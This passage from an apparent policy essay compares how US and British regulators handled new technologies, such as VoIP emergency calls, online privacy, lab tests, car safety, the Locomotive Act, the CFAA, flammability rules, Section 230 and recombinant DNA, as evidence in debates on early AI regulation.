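They were not all aware. Urgent Communications' *Public safety gets its wish* gives the dates. On 2 February 2005, Houston teenager Joyce John could not reach 911 from her family's Vonage phone after an intruder shot her parents. In March, Texas sued Vonage for deceptive advertising. Two days after the suit, a baby, Julia Waller, died in Deltona, Florida, when her mother, Cheryl, could not reach 911. Cheryl had set up the 911 feature as Vonage instructed, and learned afterwards that it sent calls to a sheriff's line that staff answered only in business hours.

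The FCC acted on 19 May 2005, about six months after the Vonage ruling. Its order, *E911 Requirements for IP-Enabled Services* (2005), gave every provider whose service connects with the phone network 120 days from the order's effective date to send emergency calls to the right operators, with the caller's registered location and a number to call back. The FCC called the deadline "aggressively short" and said further delay was too dangerous. Vonage expected to spend tens of millions of dollars on equipment. A federal appeals court upheld the order in 2006, and Congress wrote the duty into statute in 2008.

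Even then the FCC did not classify the service. It relied on its general powers over communication by wire and over telephone numbers, which it believed would apply whichever classification was right. It cited its Vonage ruling from the previous November to show that it had jurisdiction. That narrow ruling therefore gave the FCC some legal support, although it had also removed the only 911 rule that anyone had tried to impose on Vonage.

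The November ruling does not fully explain the deaths. A Minnesota rule would not have protected a family in Florida, and a federal court had already blocked Minnesota's order in 2003. Vonage also said it could not yet locate its callers accurately. But the FCC knew about the gap when it ruled. It could have required a blunt warning to customers and set a deadline for a fix, as it did six months later, when the technology had barely changed.

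More than two decades after the three rulings, the classification question is still open. By June 2024, 74.5% of US residential wireline phone connections used internet technology. Yet in *Advancing IP Interconnection* (2025), a notice of proposed rules, the FCC was still asking the public how much authority it had over how these networks exchange calls. Courts have begun to decide the question instead. In 2018, the federal appeals court that covers Minnesota held that one cable company's phone service was an information service. A different appeals court has since said that voice service, unlike broadband, "merely transmits". Public Knowledge (2026), a consumer advocacy group, cites that remark to argue for the opposite classification.

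The FCC has meanwhile added duties one at a time. *VoIP, Title II, And The "Briar Patch"* (Marashlian, 2026) lists ten, including wiretapping, disability access, outage reporting and measures against robocalls. The industry resisted classification for twenty years, but Marashlian, a lawyer who advises it, now thinks classification may be the safer option. He argues that providers carry most of the burdens of a phone company and still face state regulators and attorneys general with their own theories of what the law requires.

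Others have come to depend on the question staying open. Forty-five state attorneys general told the FCC in 2024 that classifying VoIP as telecommunications could undermine their cases against providers that carry scam calls, because the Federal Trade Commission rule they rely on may not cover telecommunications companies. Classification might have upset a few start-ups in 2004, but it would now interfere with law enforcement in most of the country. NCLC (2026), a consumer law centre, opposes classifying every form of VoIP as telecommunications for a similar reason. Public Knowledge, however, warns that the FCC must classify the service or "forfeit regulatory authority over voice service entirely". NTCA (2026), which represents rural phone companies, also wants classification, followed by light rules.

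### Online privacy

In the late 1990s, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, had to decide whether to ask for a law on what websites could do with personal data. It chose to wait and measured what happened in the meantime.

In 1998 the FTC surveyed more than 1,400 websites. In a representative sample of 674 US commercial sites, only 14% gave visitors any notice of how they collected information. The agency concluded that the industry's efforts to regulate itself had fallen short. It asked Congress for a law on children's data, and Congress passed one four months later. For adults, it let the industry keep trying to regulate itself. Online sales tripled from about $3 billion in 1997 to $9 billion in 1998, according to the FTC's *Self-Regulation and Privacy Online* (1999).

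The agency judged progress by four principles: a site should tell visitors what data it collects, give them a choice about how that data is used, let them see their own data, and keep it secure. In 1999, only 10% of sites had disclosures that touched on all four. A majority of commissioners still recommended giving self-regulation more time.

The 2000 survey changed the commissioners' minds, and they voted three to two to ask Congress for a general law. WilmerHale's *FTC Calls for Federal Online Privacy Law* reports that 97% of randomly selected sites collected personal data, 62% of those posted a privacy policy, and 20% addressed all four principles. Among the hundred most popular sites, 42% addressed all four, according to Nextgov's *FTC, senator seek online privacy rules* (2000).

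The survey results could support either side. The share of sites covering all four principles had apparently doubled in a year, which suggests that self-regulation was working, but the two surveys were not identical and four sites in five still fell short. Swindle (2000), in *Prepared Statement on Privacy Online*, called the report "embarrassingly flawed" and its reversal on self-regulation unwarranted. The agency had counted privacy notices, which were easy to count. Thomas Leary, who dissented in part, argued in the FTC's *The Federal Trade Commission's May 2000 Report To Congress on Online Privacy* (2000) that more notices did not mean better-informed customers, because the notices varied so much and a site's mere mention of privacy could mislead people into thinking it protected them.

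Congress did not pass the law. In October 2001 the FTC's new chairman, Timothy Muris, withdrew the agency's support for it. He said it was too soon to know how to write a workable statute, and pointed to the unreadable privacy notices that banks had just mailed to millions of customers under a 1999 law. His argument resembles the minimalist one, since he expected to get the broad question wrong. He also promised to increase the staff and money for privacy enforcement by half.

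The FTC then made policy through individual cases. Its main tool was a general ban on "unfair or deceptive" business practices. In the early cases it mostly accused companies of breaking their own privacy promises, so a company could lower its legal risk by promising nothing. California reduced that incentive from 2004 by requiring commercial websites to post a privacy policy.

Daniel Solove and Woodrow Hartzog, two privacy scholars, studied the FTC's settlements in *The FTC and the New Common Law of Privacy* (2014). The agency had filed roughly 170 privacy complaints since the late 1990s, and companies had settled nearly all of them. Lawyers treated the settlements as precedents when advising clients. Over time the agency went beyond enforcing companies' promises and began to expect things they had never promised, such as reasonable data security. Solove and Hartzog concluded that the settlements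 worked much like a body of common law and were more consistent than critics claimed.

This is probably the best example of narrow decisions adding up to general standards, but the comparison with common law makes the process look slightly better than it is. In court, the losing party argues its side and a judge explains why it lost. A company that settles has usually decided that fighting would cost more, and the standard it accepts may never be seriously challenged.

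When defendants challenged the FTC in court, the agency kept its ability to bring cases, but its remedies turned out to be weaker than it had assumed. A federal appeals court confirmed in 2015 that the FTC could treat poor data security as an unfair practice. In 2018 another appeals court threw out an order against LabMD, a medical laboratory, because its requirement of "reasonable" security was too vague to enforce. In 2021 the Supreme Court held unanimously that the FTC had no power to recover money for consumers under a legal provision it had used for decades.

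A narrow order can also become the basis for a much stronger one. The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive act, but it can seek penalties if the company breaks a settlement. Facebook settled privacy charges in 2011, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion, about 9% of its previous year's revenue, for violating that settlement. By then, much of the internet made its money from advertising based on personal data, and the penalty did not change that.

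By 2026 Congress still had not passed the general privacy law that the FTC requested in 2000, though about twenty states had passed their own. In 2022 the FTC began considering a broad rule on commercial surveillance, but the chair who started the project left in 2025 without proposing one.

Children's data offers a comparison, because the FTC had a statute for it from the start. The agency revised its rules under that statute in 2013 and again in 2025, so the early law did not entirely prevent later changes. Predictably, many sites responded to the law by banning children under 13, and a 2011 survey by danah boyd and colleagues found that many parents knowingly helped their children lie about their age to join Facebook. The law gave the FTC firmer powers over children's sites than it ever had over the rest of the web, but this does not show that the law made children safer.

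### Laboratory-developed tests

Most hospitals buy blood tests and similar products as kits from a manufacturer. A laboratory-developed test is one that a laboratory designs and runs itself. A 1976 statute gave the FDA power over medical devices, including test kits. The FDA later said the statute also covered laboratory-developed tests, but that it would generally use its enforcement discretion not to apply the rules to them.

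There were sensible reasons for this. In 1976 these tests were mostly simple, and a hospital's specialists used them in small numbers for patients they knew. Many were for diseases too rare for any manufacturer to bother with. Since 1988 another federal agency has inspected the laboratories. It checks that a test measures what it is supposed to, such as the level of a protein, but not whether a doctor can learn anything reliable about the patient's disease from that protein.

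The policy stayed the same when companies began to run complex genetic and cancer tests on samples mailed from all over the country. In 2008, for example, LabCorp launched a blood test for ovarian cancer called OvaSure. The FDA warned the company that it was selling the test without the required clearance, and LabCorp withdrew it within a few months. The agency could intervene in individual cases, but it rarely did. It had no general register of these tests, so it did not know how many there were.

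The FDA proposed a change in policy in 2014 but dropped the plan after the 2016 election. In 2015 it published twenty examples of tests that had harmed patients or might have. A bill to settle the matter failed in Congress in 2022. In May 2024, the agency issued a general rule that would have ended most of its enforcement discretion over four years. It estimated that the rule would affect nearly 80,000 existing tests at almost 1,200 laboratories. To limit the disruption, it planned not to enforce most requirements for tests already on the market.

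Laboratories sued, and in March 2025 a federal judge in Texas struck down the whole rule. He held that a test that professionals design and perform in their own laboratory is a service, not a device, so the 1976 statute had never covered it. The government did not appeal, and the FDA formally removed the rule in September 2025. As of 2026, the agency cannot regulate these tests as devices unless Congress changes the law or a later court rules otherwise.

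Unlike with tobacco, the FDA had claimed this power for decades. But only a court could settle whether the power existed, and nobody had a reason to sue while the FDA left laboratories alone. If the FDA had applied the statute to a handful of risky tests in the 1990s, a laboratory would probably have sued. With *Chevron* still in force, the FDA might have won. If it had lost, Congress would have known about the gap in the law thirty years sooner.

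It is much harder to say whether patients suffered from the delay. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, requiring prior approval kept good tests from patients, but it would also have caught many bad ones. In February 2020, emergency procedures required laboratories to get the FDA's authorisation before using their own coronavirus tests. The government's official test was faulty, and laboratories with working alternatives lost weeks before the agency relaxed the requirement on 29 February. But the FDA found problems with design or validation in 82 of the first 125 requests from laboratories to authorise their tests.

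### Car safety

Car safety regulation moved in the opposite direction. In 1966, Congress created a federal regulator, now called the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), and told it to write general safety standards for new cars. The agency quickly required features such as seat belts and steering columns that collapse in a crash instead of spearing the driver. Congress also gave it a narrower power. If a particular model had a safety defect, the agency could make the manufacturer notify the owners, and it later gained the power to require free repairs.

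The legal scholars Jerry Mashaw and David Harfst report in *The Struggle for Auto Safety* (1990) that by the mid-1970s the agency had nearly stopped issuing important new standards and was putting its effort into recalls. It made this shift because recalls were easier to defend in court, though nobody had concluded that they saved more lives.

To justify a general standard, the agency had to forecast how a feature would perform in millions of future crashes and show that manufacturers could build it. In 1972 a federal appeals court sent back a rule on automatic crash protection because the agency had not specified the test dummies precisely enough. In 1978 another appeals court set aside key parts of a braking rule for heavy trucks after the new systems proved unreliable on the road. To justify a recall, the agency usually had to show only that a part had failed in a significant number of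 cars. Mashaw and Harfst argue that judges were comfortable with recalls because they resembled an ordinary lawsuit over a faulty product.

The public had some influence too. The agency's rules led manufacturers to fit many 1974 models with a device that stopped the engine from starting until the people in front buckled their seat belts. Drivers hated it, and within the year Congress banned the agency from requiring it.

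Mashaw and Harfst found good evidence that the early standards had saved many lives, but very little evidence that recalls had. A standard protects people in every new car whatever causes the crash, while a recall addresses one fault in one model, and such faults cause only a small share of crashes. Recalls also depend on owners bringing their cars in. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2011 that owners had done so for only about 65% of recalled vehicles on average.

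Later studies mostly reach the same conclusion about standards but find more benefit in recalls. Charles Kahane estimated for NHTSA in 2015 that safety technologies had saved about 613,000 lives in the United States between 1960 and 2012, more than half of them through seat belts. That figure overstates what the rules achieved, because it includes features that manufacturers fitted voluntarily and because seat belts saved far more people once states made drivers wear them. Yong-Kyun Bae and Hugo Benítez-Silva (2011) found that a 10% rise in a model's recall rate reduced its accidents by roughly 1%. The prospect of a recall may also make manufacturers more careful, an effect that none of these figures would capture.

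The agency's retreat left the question of airbags undecided. NHTSA first proposed requiring airbags or something similar in 1969, then adopted, delayed, rewrote and revoked the requirement. In 1983 the Supreme Court held that the agency had revoked it without an adequate reason. Congress eventually required airbags in all new cars from the 1998 model year. In the meantime, thousands of people died in crashes they would probably have survived with an airbag.

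But early airbags also killed about 290 people in low-speed crashes in the United States between 1990 and 2008, many of them children and small adults. One reason was a federal test that encouraged manufacturers to make airbags powerful enough to stop an adult man who was not wearing a seat belt. NHTSA changed the test in 1997, and nearly all the deaths were in cars built before 1998. The broad rule contained a serious error, which the agency corrected after injuries revealed it.

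NHTSA now uses a mixture of tools. Twenty carmakers promised in 2016 to fit automatic emergency braking, and in 2024 the agency issued a general rule requiring a more capable version from 2029. For automated driving, it has relied on recalls and on crash reports, which it has required since 2021. Software improves recalls in one respect, because a manufacturer can update every connected car without waiting for its owner to visit a garage. In December 2023 Tesla recalled more than two million cars in this way to add warnings to its Autopilot system. An update that reaches nearly every car can still fail to solve the problem, and within months NHTSA had opened an inquiry into whether Tesla's fix was adequate, since some of the updated cars had crashed.

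### Comparing the four

| | Question left open | What the agency did instead | Could it act later? | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internet telephony | Is it legally a telephone service? | Ruled on single services, then added duties one by one | Yes on emergency calls, in about six months | Still unclassified |
| Online privacy | Should every website meet minimum standards? | Surveyed websites, then brought individual cases | Partly, with weaker remedies than it expected | No general federal law; about twenty state laws |
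| Laboratory tests | Must a laboratory's own tests meet the rules for devices? | Very little | No; a court struck down its rule | No power over the tests as devices |
| Car safety | Which new safety features should every car have? | Recalled defective models | Yes, but slowly | Recalls, crash reports and occasional general rules |

Of the four regulators, the FDA came closest to simply waiting, and it fared worst. Each year it did not act, there were more tests and laboratories for a later rule to disrupt, and the agency still had no court ruling on its powers or reliable count of what it claimed to regulate. When it acted, it had to deal with an entire industry at once.

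The agencies that made narrow rulings kept more of their power, because a small early decision gave them a basis for acting when a specific harm appeared. The FCC could act quickly on emergency calls because it had already established that internet telephony fell under federal authority. The FTC could fine Facebook because it had an earlier settlement to enforce.

Narrow rulings did much less to settle the wider questions. Minimalists expect that a question left open will eventually reach someone better placed to answer it. In these histories, Congress did respond to specific problems the public could easily picture, including children's data, emergency calls and airbags. It never decided what internet telephony is or what duties every website has to its visitors. The FCC opened a general rulemaking in March 2004 to answer the first question, and lawyers were still citing that proceeding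 in 2026.

The effect of a narrow ruling also depended on whether the agency left states free to regulate. The FTC's cases left states free to pass privacy laws, and many did. The FCC blocked Minnesota's rules before it had any of its own. For several months, Vonage's customers had no protection against a useless 911 service except the company's goodwill and a court order requiring it to keep offering its existing service.

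### The limits of case histories

Four cases cannot show how often waiting fails. These four are also a biased sample, because scholars and journalists write about delays that ended in a lawsuit or a death. If a regulator ignored a new product and nothing bad happened, probably nobody wrote a book about it. A fair test would begin with a list of technologies that regulators left alone and follow all of them, including those that caused no harm.

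The comparison between narrow rulings and bare waiting is weaker than it looks in the table. The FDA waited longer than the FCC, but it also relied on an older statute, faced opponents that included respected hospitals, and went before a court that did not have to defer to its interpretation. Any of these might explain why it lost. All four agencies are also American, so they share a Congress that seldom passes broad technology laws and courts that make rulemaking slow. A European regulator might have found it easier to return to the questions it had postponed.

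Nor can anyone observe what would have happened if the regulators had acted differently. If the FCC had treated Vonage as a telephone company in 2004, Cheryl Waller might have been able to reach an ambulance. But Vonage and its smaller rivals might also have gone out of business under rules designed for monopolies, leaving customers with the old phone companies and higher bills. Jeff Pulver, who founded Free World Dialup, predicted that even the 2005 emergency-call order could drive independent providers out of the market.

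Histories are more useful for disproving sweeping claims than for proving them. The emergency-call order shows that an agency can leave a broad question open without losing its power, and the laboratory-test judgment shows that asserting a power for a long time doesn't guarantee that an agency will keep it.

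## Broad technology rules written early

Legislatures and agencies have also written general rules for technologies that were still changing, instead of waiting or ruling case by case. Some of these rules went badly wrong and lasted for decades. Opponents of early AI regulation often cite the oldest of them, Britain's "red flag" law.

### The Locomotive Act

The Locomotive Act of 1865 limited self-propelled road vehicles to 4 miles an hour in the country and 2 in towns. Each needed a crew of three, one of whom had to walk at least 60 yards ahead with a red flag, warn riders and help frightened horses past. Most of the vehicles were steam traction engines, some weighing 14 tons, which hauled loads and powered farm machinery.

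The Act replaced a system of narrow decisions. Since 1861 the Home Secretary had been able to restrict engines in a particular district after complaints from local people. According to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, Sir George Grey told the Commons in April 1865 that he had never banned an engine under this power but had confined engines to night hours in several districts. Farmers objected, and Grey thought their complaint reasonable, since the engines had to travel from farm to farm. So the Act was partly meant to help the people who used the machines, though it later became a byword for hostility to them.

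Members of Parliament knew they were guessing at the right distance. One wanted the walker 100 yards ahead, and another replied that at that distance he might as well be in the next parish. Sir Edward Dering doubted that a committee could set the distance accurately, because it depended on the road. Members voted 90 to 32 to change "not less than" sixty yards to "not more than", but the final Act, as quoted in AEI's *Regulating Complex and Uncertain AI Technologies* (2025), still required "not less than". One member argued that the public's real security was the owner's liability for accidents, which is roughly Dickinson's position on AI. Parliament kept that liability but also required the walker.

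None of them could have foreseen the light petrol car, which Karl Benz patented in 1886. But the Act defined a locomotive so loosely that it covered cars. In 1881 a court applied it to a steam-powered tricycle. By 1896 judges had extended it to anything not moved by a man's or a horse's legs, as Lord Harris complained in Hansard.

The damage was real but probably smaller than is often claimed. Traffic in Towns' *The growth of motor traffic* dates the first car on British roads to 1888 and estimates that the law held cars back "for a few years". By 1914 Britain had nearly 400,000 motor vehicles. Meanwhile, French and German firms took the lead, and the minister Henry Chaplin told the Commons, according to Hansard, that foreigners held the chief patents. AEI adds that the rule left pedestrians unprepared for fast vehicles, so more people were hurt after it ended, but gives no figures. Early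 legislation also helped steam vehicles, though its critics rarely mention this. Nicholson (1982), in *The Losing Battle, 1861–81*, reports that road steamers multiplied after the first Locomotive Act gave them legal recognition and ended discriminatory tolls.

In 1878 Parliament shortened the distance to twenty yards and dropped the flag from the English rule, although ministers were still describing a flag in 1896. The government introduced its first bill to exempt cars in June 1895, and a minister told the Commons that the existing law "practically prohibited" them (Hansard). That government fell within days, but its successor passed a similar measure in 1896 that exempted vehicles under three tons and left the heavy engines under the old rules. The correction came 31 years after the original Act and 15 years after the tricycle case.

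The Act had an expiry date. In July 1867 a member asked the Chancellor of the Exchequer whether the government would continue it, along with laws on extradition, dockyards and church estates. According to Hansard, the Chancellor replied that a bill covering all expiring laws would appear that night. Hansard's index lists the Act in debates on such bills in 1902, 1912 and 1922, which suggests that Parliament kept renewing it in bulk. *How Not to Embarrass the Future* (Dickinson and Frazier, 2025) recommends sunset clauses for AI laws because a rule must then "earn renewal with evidence", but this Act's expiry date apparently did not have that effect.

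The 1896 reformers were also "legislating somewhat in the dark", as Lord Harris admitted, but they left much of the detail to the Local Government Board, a government department. The former minister Anthony Mundella had urged the Commons to keep matters like speed and wheel width out of the statute so that officials could adapt the rules as the invention developed. The Board set a limit of 12 miles an hour, and Parliament raised it to 20 in 1903. The 1896 law was broad and early, like the one before it, but much easier to adjust.

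### The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act

The US Congress passed the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in 1986, when few people had ever connected one computer to another. The Act made it a crime to access certain computers without authorisation or to "exceed authorized access". At first it mainly protected government and bank computers. In 1996 Congress extended it to computers used in interstate commerce, which came to mean almost anything with an internet connection.

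The Act's drafters were thinking of outsiders breaking into a mainframe. They could hardly have known that most adults would spend their working hours on an employer's computer, or that nearly every website would have terms of use that few people read. If breaking those terms counts as exceeding authorised access, a person who lies about their weight on a dating site may be committing a federal crime.

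Starting in 2001, several appeals courts adopted readings of this kind, at least for employees who misused their access, while others rejected them. Mann, in *Diverse six-justice majority rejects broad reading of computer-fraud law*, notes that the Department of Justice had argued for the broad reading in recent years. The best-known defendant under the Act was Aaron Swartz, a programmer who used the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's network to download millions of academic articles. He killed himself in 2013 while awaiting trial. Members of Congress introduced a bill in his name to narrow the Act, but it did not pass.

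The Supreme Court first interpreted the Act in 2021, as Cooley's *US Supreme Court Narrows Scope of Computer Fraud and Abuse Act* (2021) notes. Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had accepted about $5,000 to look up a licence plate in a police database that he was entitled to use at work. The justices held, by six votes to three, that this did not violate the Act. Under the ruling, people exceed their authorised access when they open files or folders that are off limits to them, but not when they look at permitted files for a bad reason.

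The correction was itself narrow. In a footnote, the Court left open whether only a technical barrier such as a password can put a file off limits, or whether a contract or workplace policy can do so too. A company that forbids automated copying of its public website therefore still can't be sure whether the Act helps it.

Congress amended the Act repeatedly during this 35-year delay, including in 1994, 1996, 2001 and 2008, so it had not simply forgotten the law. Most of the amendments widened the Act or raised its penalties. Prosecutors and companies whose data had been stolen asked for those changes. The employees and security researchers whom the wide reading threatened were scattered, and few knew they were at risk.

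The Act has also done what Congress wanted. In 1990 a jury convicted Robert Morris, a graduate student whose self-copying program had disabled thousands of computers two years earlier. Prosecutors have used the Act against plain computer break-ins ever since. The trouble came from one loose phrase, and most people would want to forbid the other conduct the Act covers. If the Act had been given an expiry date, its useful part could have lapsed along with the phrase.

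### California's flammability standard

In 1975 a California agency began enforcing Technical Bulletin 117, a standard for upholstered furniture. Among other things, the standard required sofa foam to withstand a small open flame for 12 seconds. The bulletin did not mention any particular chemical, but the cheapest way to pass the test was to add flame retardants to the foam, sometimes several per cent of its weight.

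California is too large a market for most furniture makers to ignore, and few wanted a separate production line for it. Dickinson and Frazier observe that the state's rule effectively became a national standard. A team led by the chemist Heather Stapleton tested foam from 102 American couches in 2012 and found flame retardants in 85% of them.

The agency could not have known in 1975 how readily these chemicals would leave the foam, settle in household dust and build up in people. But a warning came in 1977, when the chemists Arlene Blum and Bruce Ames reported that a related flame retardant in children's pyjamas caused mutations. Federal regulators banned it from sleepwear that year, but nobody applied the lesson to sofas. In 2008 Ami Zota and colleagues found that Californian homes had four to ten times as much of one group of retardants in their dust as homes elsewhere in North America,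 and that Californians had nearly twice as much in their blood as other Americans. Other researchers followed mothers and children in New York and California and found that children with higher exposure before birth scored lower on tests of attention and intelligence. These studies cannot rule out every other explanation, but several had similar results.

The standard offered little protection from fire. A sofa fire usually starts in the cover, and by the time it reaches the foam it is much bigger than the flame used in the test. Staff at the US Consumer Product Safety Commission burned full-size chairs and reported in 2012 that treated foam gave no practically significant improvement in safety.

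Several bills to change the standard failed in the California legislature. In 2012 the *Chicago Tribune* revealed that Citizens for Fire Safety, which had campaigned against such bills, was a front for the three largest makers of flame retardants. Its star witness, a burn surgeon, had told legislators about a baby who died in a fire on an untreated pillow, but the newspaper could find no such case.

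Governor Jerry Brown ordered a revision that June, and the agency adopted one about 17 months later, in November 2013, 38 years after the original rule. The new test uses a smouldering cigarette instead of an open flame, and manufacturers can pass it without adding chemicals. One chemical company sued and lost. Congress later made the revised standard national law from 2021.

### Section 230

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act is a broad early rule that protects an industry instead of restricting it. In 1995 a New York judge held that Prodigy, an online service, could be liable for a user's defamatory post because it moderated its message boards. An earlier court had ruled that a rival that did not moderate was not liable. Together, the two rulings gave companies a reason not to remove anything. Congress responded in February 1996 by providing that no online service shall be "treated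 as the publisher or speaker" of information that someone else supplies.

Kenneth Zeran's case settled the scope of that sentence. In 1995 somebody posted advertisements on AOL for T-shirts joking about the Oklahoma City bombing and gave Zeran's phone number. At one point he received an abusive call about every two minutes. He asked AOL to remove the posts, but more appeared. In 1997 a federal appeals court held that Section 230 protected AOL even after Zeran had told the company about the posts. A bookshop given similar notice might have been liable. The ruling became the standard reading in other courts.

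In 1996 Congress was thinking of message boards. It could not have known that companies would later use software to choose what billions of people see by predicting what will hold their attention. The family of Nohemi Gonzalez, a student whom Islamic State gunmen killed in Paris in 2015, argued that YouTube's recommendations of the group's videos were Google's own conduct. At the Supreme Court hearing, Justice Elena Kagan said the justices were not "the nine greatest experts on the internet". The Court declined to answer the question in *Gonzalez v. Google* (2023), disposing of the case in three pages because the family's claim would probably fail on other grounds.

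In 2026, thirty years after Section 230 passed, its central sentence is unchanged. Congress has made one substantial exception, for sex trafficking, in 2018. Lower courts have been more willing to limit the law. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that Section 230 did not protect TikTok when its algorithm recommended a choking "challenge" to a ten-year-old girl, who died attempting it. Other plaintiffs now sue over a product's design instead of the content on it. Section 230 covers only information that someone else provides, so it may not protect a company whose chatbot generates harmful text. Two of the law's original sponsors have said that it should not protect companies in such cases.

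Whether any of this was a mistake depends on what one values. Review sites, discussion forums and Wikipedia would be much riskier to run without the protection, but it leaves people in Zeran's position with only an anonymous stranger to sue. Either way, the law stopped courts from working out the liability of online services case by case, as they had begun to do with Prodigy and its rival. Anyone who prefers the common law to early statutes should therefore count Section 230 as an early statute, even if they like the result.

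### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and grow it inside bacteria. Some worried that a gut bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape and spread cancer. In 1974 a group led by Paul Berg asked colleagues worldwide to suspend the riskiest experiments, and in February 1975 about 140 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California to discuss how to resume.

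The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds most US biomedical research, issued guidelines in June 1976. They banned some experiments and sorted the rest by danger into four levels of laboratory security. The highest level required sealed cabinets and air locks. For many experiments, researchers also had to use weakened bacteria that could barely survive outside the laboratory. Scientists who broke the guidelines risked losing federal money. The guidelines did not bind private companies, though most said they would comply.

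NIH issued the guidelines without knowing whether the danger existed, and then set about finding out. In June 1977, specialists in infectious disease met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, and concluded that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to cause an epidemic, whatever genes it carried. In a high-security building, NIH scientists put the DNA of a mouse cancer virus into bacteria and gave them to mice. The mice that ate the bacteria did not catch the virus. Also in 1977, other biologists discovered that animal genes contain long interruptions that bacteria cannot edit out, which meant bacteria were less likely to produce a dangerous animal protein by accident.

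NIH relaxed the guidelines substantially in December 1978, two and a half years after issuing them, and again in 1980. By 1982 researchers could do most of the work with ordinary precautions. The strict phase delayed some research, and James Watson, who co-discovered DNA's structure, came to see the whole episode as an overreaction. Its defenders reply that it kept public trust when the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, had acted on its own to halt some of the work at Harvard.

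Congress nearly put rules on recombinant DNA into law. Members introduced more than a dozen bills in 1977 and 1978, some of which would have set up a national licensing system, but none passed. If one had, revising the rules would have taken much longer, because Congress, rather than the director of a research agency, would have had to act on the evidence from Falmouth and the mice.

### Why one correction was fast

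The table gives two figures for each delay. The second is counted from the first clear sign of a problem: the tricycle case, the first appeals ruling to interpret the hacking law broadly, the pyjama study, Zeran's case and the Falmouth meeting.

| Rule | Years from adoption to major correction | Years from first clear sign | Who could revise it | Who gained from keeping it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
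| Locomotive Act | 31 | 15 | Parliament | Horse trades; people who paid for road repairs |
| Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | 35 | 20 | Congress; courts | Prosecutors; employers |
| Flammability standard | 38 | 36 | A state agency | Makers of flame retardants |
| Section 230 | None by 2026 | 29, if it is an error | Congress; courts | Online platforms |
| Recombinant DNA guidelines | 2.5 | 1.5 | The director of NIH | Almost nobody |

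An agency can be slower than a legislature to correct its rules. The slowest correction in the table was to a bulletin from the California bureau, which could have changed it in any year after 1975 and did so fairly quickly once the governor told it to. The power to revise a rule helps only if somebody wants to use it, and the Locomotive Act's renewals show that a scheduled renewal date doesn't make anyone want to.

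Evidence explains more of the difference. NIH paid for experiments to test its own assumptions, and the results went to the people who could change the guidelines. The California bureau tested whether foam passed the flame test but did not measure what was in people's blood. University scientists did that decades later, and they had no power over the standard. Nobody in the British government was studying what the Locomotive Act prevented, and there was probably no way to count the cars that went unbuilt.

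The biggest difference is probably who bore the burden of the mistake. Excessive caution about recombinant DNA burdened a few thousand biologists who understood the evidence, knew which experiments they were missing and could telephone the officials in charge. No company made money from the air locks. In California the burden fell on everyone who owned a sofa, and three companies had a large interest in the rule. The Locomotive Act mostly hurt manufacturers who did not yet exist. As with the payment cap, a mistaken rule is easier to correct when it burdens established companies.

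The recombinant DNA case has limits as a model for AI. The evidence was reassuring, so revising the rules gave an influential group what it wanted, and nobody knows whether NIH would have tightened them as quickly if the mice had fallen ill. Biologists advising NIH also stood to gain from looser rules, and in 1978 the government added more members from outside the field to the advisory committee. A mouse experiment produces results in weeks, but the effects of widely used AI agents may take years to show up in data.

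### Does early technology law usually misfire?

Dickinson believes so and gives three historical examples. The Catholic Church first called printing a "divine art" and then drew up an index of forbidden books. In 1899 a Brooklyn newspaper warned that magazines would cause "brain-rot contagion". In 1954 a psychiatrist blamed comic books for juvenile crime, the Senate held hearings, and publishers adopted a code that made American comics bland for decades.

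These stories show that people panic about new media. They are weaker evidence that legislators forecast badly. Kings and popes who licensed printers understood printing well enough and meant to suppress dissent. In Dickinson's account, the magazine scare led to no law. Publishers adopted the comics code themselves under threat, so it is as much a warning about agency threats and industry rules as about statutes. Dickinson and Frazier also cite the "mountain" of rules on elevators, but they don't say what harm those rules did, and elevators have become one of the safest ways to travel.

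Dickinson has a better argument from ignorance. Scientists still disagree about the effects of moderate drinking after centuries of experience, so he asks how legislators can hope to write wise laws about generative AI. But governments set alcohol limits for drivers without settling the effects of moderate drinking, and those limits have saved many lives. A broad rule can require only a little knowledge of its subject. The flammability standard required much more, because it assumed that passing a 12-second test meant a safer home and that whatever manufacturers added to pass it would be harmless.

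The flammability standard is the clearest failure of the five rules. The Locomotive Act may have suited 14-ton steam engines, but it failed when applied to cars, which its drafters had never seen. The hacking law combined a useful prohibition with a badly drafted phrase, people still argue about Section 230, and the DNA guidelines were too strict for a few years. The record is mixed, and the sample is not random, since writers choose the red flag rule because it is funny and everyone knows that cars succeeded.

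People tend to forget early rules that worked. The Air Commerce Act of 1926 required American pilots to get licences and aircraft to pass inspections when commercial flying had barely begun. Much of the aviation industry wanted it, because passengers were afraid to fly. Britain's 1990 law on human embryos set a 14-day limit on research and created an authority to license laboratories, and scientists worked under it for decades with comparatively little complaint. These examples don't prove that early rules usually succeed. As with waiting, only a full list of cases, including the unremarkable ones, could show how often early rules fail.

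The cases more firmly support a narrower claim in Dickinson and Frazier's article, that statutes are "sticky". Mistaken early rules generally took decades to correct, and the people they harmed often had no easy way to press for a change. California's privacy law is a partial exception. Dickinson describes how legislators rushed it through in 2018 to head off a stricter ballot measure, with lobbyists supplying some of the language. Two years later, voters approved a ballot measure that strengthened the law and created an agency to enforce it. Ordinary people had a way to reopen the question, which sofa buyers did not, and a wealthy property developer was willing to pay for the campaign.

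## Statistical studies of unclear rules, early rules and self-regulation

Statistical studies can include the uneventful cases that histories leave out, because a researcher can take every device approval or every app in a database. Finding something to compare the results with is harder. For example, if a third of the apps sold in Europe disappear in the year a new law takes effect, but a quarter of apps disappear everywhere else too, most of the European loss probably has a cause other than the law.

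### What unclear standards cost

The riskiest medical devices, such as heart valves, need FDA approval before they can be sold in the United States. The first company to apply with a new type of device has no earlier approval to follow. Ariel Stern, an economist at Harvard Business School, measured the disadvantage of going first in *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017). The data, which Stern (2014) described in a conference paper, cover approvals from 1977 to 2007.

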